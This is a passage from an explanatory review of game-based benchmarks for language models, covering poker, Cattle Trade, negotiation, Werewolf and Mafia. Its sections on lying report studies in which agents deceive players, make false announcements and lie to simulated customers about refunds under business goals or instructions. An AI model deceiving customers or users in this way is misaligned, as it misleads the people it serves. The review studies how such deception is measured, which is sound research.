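The rankings of the seven models in Cattle Trade and Chatbot Arena differ only by two swaps of adjacent models. Their rank correlation is 0.93, and only 17 of the 5,040 possible orders would match the Chatbot Arena ranking at least that closely.

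Across the six models the index covers, its rank correlation with Cattle Trade is only 0.26, compared with 0.89 for Chatbot Arena. Much of the disagreement comes from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which is second in Cattle Trade and last in the index. The index's correlation for the other five models is 0.70.

Müller and Müller suggest that long games need abilities, such as keeping track of the situation and adapting one's spending, that fixed tests don't measure and conversations measure only partly. Their comparison can't confirm this, because the settings also differed. The index scores come from running GPT-5.4 Nano at extra-high reasoning effort, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 with reasoning turned on, while every model played Cattle Trade at low effort. Extra reasoning may explain why GPT-5.4 Nano is second in the index and fifth in the game. Running the index's tests at low effort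 would show how much of the difference between the rankings remains.

Other game benchmarks correlate less with general rankings. *Evaluating from Benign to Dynamic Adversarial* (2025), which uses games from the television series *Squid Game*, reports a correlation of 0.37 with Chatbot Arena. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) had models play eight text games against a fixed opponent, Qwen2.5-32B, and compared the ranking with nine existing benchmarks, where the highest rank correlation was 0.66. Both papers interpret these low correlations as a sign that games measure something different from existing benchmarks.

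But luck also lowers correlations. If luck causes half the variance in a game's scores, even a perfect measure of the same ability would correlate with them at only √0.5 ≈ 0.71. Completely random scores would correlate with nothing, so the game could be mistaken for a test of a new ability. Designers should therefore run the whole benchmark twice. If the two runs agree closely with each other but not with Chatbot Arena, the game probably measures something that Chatbot Arena doesn't.

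How closely game scores match other benchmark scores also varies by game. *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* compares video-game scores with 20 established benchmarks and finds that Sokoban scores correlate with mathematics and coding scores, while Tetris and 2048 scores are more closely related to pattern recognition scores.

### Poker questions and poker play

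PokerBench, the set of solved poker positions, allows a more direct check because its questions are about the same game that models play in a real match. Zhuang and colleagues took three versions of Llama-3-8B from different stages of the same training, which scored 59, 66 and 78 percent on the benchmark. Each pair played 50,000 hands, and the higher-scoring version always won, by 25 to 51 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100).

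The best version then played GPT-4, which had scored only 54 percent, and lost by 22 bb/100 over just 1,000 hands. If the hands varied as much as those in Burch and colleagues' simulations, the standard error is about 41 bb/100, so GPT-4's win could easily be luck. The result is still surprising, because the best version had scored 25 points higher than GPT-4, and a version of Llama that scored 20 points higher than another had beaten it by 51 bb/100.

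Llama lost to GPT-4 partly because of the "donk bet", a bet into the player who led the betting in the previous round. Equilibrium players rarely make this bet, so Llama had seen few examples in training, and GPT-4 won every hand in which it used the bet. GPT-4 was not the near-perfect opponent that PokerBench's questions assume.

In *Evaluating LLMs as Poker Players*, Sattiraju tested seven newer models on all 11,000 PokerBench positions to examine what the score measures. GPT-5 mini chose the right action in 59.9 percent of them and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 59.3 percent. When the bet size also had to be right, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored higher, with 53.9 percent to GPT-5 mini's 52.6 percent.

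Sattiraju then compared ways of predicting which answers each model would get right. One gave each model a single skill level, and others gave it separate levels for different kinds of position, such as those where the right action is to call. Their scores are average log-likelihoods, where closer to zero is better and a coin flip scores −0.69:

| Prediction method | Score |
|---|---|
| One skill level per model | −0.88 |
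| Separate levels for folding, checking, calling and betting | −0.60 |
| Separate levels for 11 combinations of action and poker skill | −0.55 |

Sattiraju concludes that a single accuracy figure doesn't show real differences between models. The gain from using separate levels is smaller than it looks, because the single-level method did worse than a coin flip. Always predicting each model's average accuracy would score about −0.67, but the separate levels still beat that, so the conclusion probably holds.

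The clearest example is Qwen2.5-7B, which did better than any other model on positions where the right action is to call, but only because it calls indiscriminately. It did worst on every other kind of position, and its overall accuracy was 27.0 percent. The four actions are about equally common among PokerBench's correct answers, so always calling would score about 25 percent, as would always folding. In the GTO Wizard benchmark, however, always checking or calling lost 176 bb/100 more than always folding, so two players with the same PokerBench score can get very different results in actual play.

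PokerBench is useful for checking whether training has improved one model. The evidence that it can rank different models is much weaker, and Sattiraju did not have the seven models play each other.

### Negotiation and procurement

Müller and Müller mention negotiation and procurement as reasons for building Cattle Trade, but say nobody has tested whether the same failures appear in other economic settings. Kelly writes that Werewolf tests the communication and negotiation abilities that agents need in business, but cites no evidence that the results carry over. No study appears to have ranked models in a game of bluffing or bidding and then checked whether the ranking holds in real negotiation or purchasing.

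The closest evidence comes from experiments that train models on games and test them on other games or tasks. Training on Sokoban or Tetris in *lmgame-Bench* improved results in other games, in a block-stacking planning task and in WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent looks for a product that fits a request. *Orak* (2025) reports that training on 12 video games sometimes improved results in mathematics and WebShop, though a Llama model with one billion parameters did not benefit. *GlyphBench* (2026) cites a study in which training on visual games helped with mathematical and spatial reasoning. WebShop is the closest of these tasks to procurement, but the agent does not bargain with a seller.

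*Strat-Reasoner* (He, Lai and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, to reason about its opponent's intentions and predictions in games with hidden information. One version practised Kuhn poker and then played Leduc hold'em, a slightly larger poker game it had not trained on. The table shows normalised scores against an equilibrium player, averaged over the two seats.

| Model | Kuhn poker | Leduc hold'em |
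|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 70.4 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-4B after training on Kuhn poker | 92.3 | 68.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 82.1 | 87.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.1 | 90.2 |

Training on Kuhn poker added about 22 points in that game and 10 in Leduc hold'em, which the model had not practised, so some of the skill transferred. But the trained model was 10 points ahead of GPT-5 mini in Kuhn and 19 points behind it in Leduc. A high Kuhn score is much weaker evidence of general poker skill when the model has trained on Kuhn. Skill is likely to transfer less easily to negotiation than between two small poker games.

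Negotiation also differs from these games. Players in Cattle Trade can't talk, so they bargain only through bids and secret offers. A buyer and a supplier can both gain from a deal and may need to work together again. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), a paper on language models as negotiators, cites evidence that leading language models form sophisticated models of their opponents in repeated rock-paper-scissors. As its title suggests, the paper treats understanding the other side and negotiating well as separate abilities.

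Even experience with one kind of negotiation may not transfer to another. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, a program that had learned to make isolated one-on-one deals did badly in a market with rivals. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) avoids the problem by training a model directly on bargaining. Similarly, a company that needs a negotiating agent could test it in simulations of the company's own kind of deal.

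A study of transfer would have to show that the game adds information to general rankings. Suppose that, across many models, game scores have a correlation of 0.6 with negotiation results. That sounds useful, but both may simply reflect general ability. If game scores correlate at 0.8 with Chatbot Arena ratings and negotiation results at 0.7, the correlation that remains after accounting for those ratings is

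(0.6 − 0.8 × 0.7) / √((1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.7²)) ≈ 0.09.

In this case, the game would add almost nothing to what Chatbot Arena already shows. Even if the remaining correlation were 0.5, a study would need about 30 models to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

### Able to lie or inclined to lie

In Werewolf or Mafia, the rules require some players to deceive the others, and everybody knows this. Winning as a wolf shows that a model can deceive under those conditions, but not that it would lie to a customer. Losing is also ambiguous, because the model may be bad at lying or unwilling to lie.

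Several teams in the MindGames competition reported that their models were reluctant to lie explicitly when playing as Mafia. *MINDGAMES* attributes this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and can make it favour the truth. If so, training that makes a model more honest could also lower its score.

The competition did not measure how much reluctance to deceive affects play. Mafia was still the strongest role. A Mafia player can often stay vague while the villagers accuse each other. Team Tungsten's first agent had a problem unrelated to reluctance. It often revealed its role in public messages by accident, until the team separated its private reasoning from what it said.

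A designer could test for reluctance to lie by adding a sentence to the prompt saying that all players have agreed to the game and expect lies. If a model then wins many more games as Mafia but its results as a villager stay the same, reluctance was probably lowering its score.

Measuring the inclination to lie needs a setting in which nobody asks for lies. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) presents such a test, KnownLieBench, in which models work as customer-service agents. One case works like this:

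1. The model reads the company's policy and a customer's record, then answers a neutral question, such as whether the customer is entitled to a refund to their card.
2. If the answer is right, the model knows the truth, and the case counts towards the results.
3. The model talks to a simulated customer under one of three conditions. It has no reason to deny the refund, or it has a business goal that favours denying it, or it has an explicit instruction to deny it and invent a reason.
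4. A judge model looks for false claims and must quote the agent's exact words.

Eighteen models each completed 1,008 conversations across eight areas, including airline refunds and debt collection. Some rarely lied when given only the business goal, while others lied in several areas. Explicit instructions to lie substantially increased lying in most models. How a model behaves when told to lie is therefore a poor guide to how it behaves without that instruction, and playing a wolf is closer to being told to lie.

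In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents in a game about sustainability announced what they would do on the next turn. Without permission to lie, 44 percent of the announcements were false, and with permission, 65 percent were. Most of the increase came from agents that named one target and attacked another, which rose from 17 to 34 percent. The 44 percent figure may overstate dishonesty, because it also counts agents that made an honest announcement and then changed their minds. The increase is better evidence that permission matters.

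Games can also put a cooperative model at a disadvantage. *A Robot is Sprinting Towards You* (Liang, 2026) describes 30 battle royale games between 11 models, where the last survivor wins. Grok 4.1 Fast won 13 games. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which kept proposing alliances and telling others where it was, won five. Liang argues that the cooperative model is the better choice for most real uses.

This is a weak illustration, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 still won more games than the other nine models, and the experiment didn't test whether its friendliness caused its losses. Liang works for OpenRouter, a company that sells access to models.

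### Whether these benchmarks encourage deception

Companies want their models to rank highly, and a model can rise in a Werewolf ranking by lying better. A critic can therefore object that such benchmarks reward developers for making their models deceptive. Kelly argues for Werewolf on the grounds that players also have to detect lies, that the game lets researchers study deception without real-world harm, and that the results can help build agents that protect people from bad actors. These points partly answer the objection.

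Some evidence suggests that developers would respond to the incentive. In the MindGames competition, RLGaming's prompts for GPT-5 included a plan to cooperate early in the Prisoner's Dilemma to build trust and then defect. In2AI's success with a small model showed how much training on the games themselves can help.

It is less clear whether learning to deceive in a game would make a model more dishonest elsewhere. In KnownLieBench's training experiments, rewarding honesty reduced lying under the business goal, while rewarding successful deception did not make lying more frequent. But rewarding deception did make the model's lies more successful in conversations where it had no reason to lie. The models practised in customer service, so the experiment doesn't show what training on Werewolf would do. A direct test would be to train a model on Werewolf and measure its honesty with KnownLieBench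 before and after.

Kelly's argument is a good reason to run these games, since developers need to know how well their models can deceive, but it is a weaker reason to rank models by total wins. The game is harmless, but a developer may release a model that has learned from it. Total wins also don't show whether a model improved at lying or at detecting lies. In the Clocktower tournament, for example, OpenAI's models had their main advantage on the good team.

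Benchmark designers could keep most of the benefit by ranking models only on how well they detect lies told by a fixed opponent, and reporting success at lying separately as a safety measurement. *WOLF* (2025) makes this easier by labelling statements in Werewolf as deceptive or honest, using the judgements of both the speaker and the other players. Researchers can then count how often a model lies and how often it recognises a lie, even when its team wins for some other reason. The fixed opponent would need replacing from time to time, as developers learned its habits.

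### Memorised answers

A model can also do well because it remembers a game from its training data. *lmgame-Bench* tested this with Ace Attorney, a courtroom game whose dialogue fans have transcribed online. Models whose replies were closer to the fan transcripts tended to score higher. When *lmgame-Bench* masked names, paraphrased the text and required the models to reason, this link disappeared, and the ranking followed a judge's ratings of the models' reasoning.

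In a similar test for Super Mario Bros., models had to put shuffled images from the first level in order. A few did moderately well, but this didn't predict how far they got in the game.

Whether memorised strategy is a problem depends on what the score is used to show. A poker player who has memorised which hands to play is better at poker, but that knowledge may not help in a new game. Cattle Trade makes it easy to check whether a model relies on memorised strategy, because its software can change the number of cards in a set from two to five and the number of animals from one to ten. Remembered advice about the standard game should help less when a set has three cards, while a model that works out each card's value should adapt.

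### How good the best model is

A rating only compares models with each other, so the top model may still play badly. In Cattle Trade, Gemini 3 Flash completed an average of 3.96 sets per game, while Claude Haiku 4.5 completed fewer than 1.7. Without a standard from outside the group, we cannot tell whether four sets is good play.

Poker has such standards. GPT-5.3's loss to the GTO Wizard program put it about three quarters of the way from always folding to perfect play. This is only a rough measure of skill, because always folding is an arbitrary starting point, but it would make sense even if no other model had been tested.

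Human players are the most useful standard for games without a known solution, but comparisons with people are rare. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes one in Werewolf, where a system that combined GPT-4 with a policy trained on rewards won as many games as people did when playing the wolf. The result applies to the whole system, and GPT-4 alone might have done worse.

*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) compares how models and people negotiate, using 1,000 negotiation phases from human games. It found substantial gaps, and Magistral, a 24-billion-parameter model, came closest to the human style. The comparison measures similarity, so a model that negotiated much better than people would also look different from them.

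A human baseline for Cattle Trade could reuse the setup in which each language model plays against three programs. Both beginners and experienced players should take part, because a model that beats beginners may still be far from expert play. They should have the same information as the models, and a notepad. About 100 games per group would give a win rate with a margin of error of 10 percentage points, or somewhat more if each person played several games. Researchers could then compare each group's win rate with Gemini 3 Flash's 67.9 percent against the same programs.
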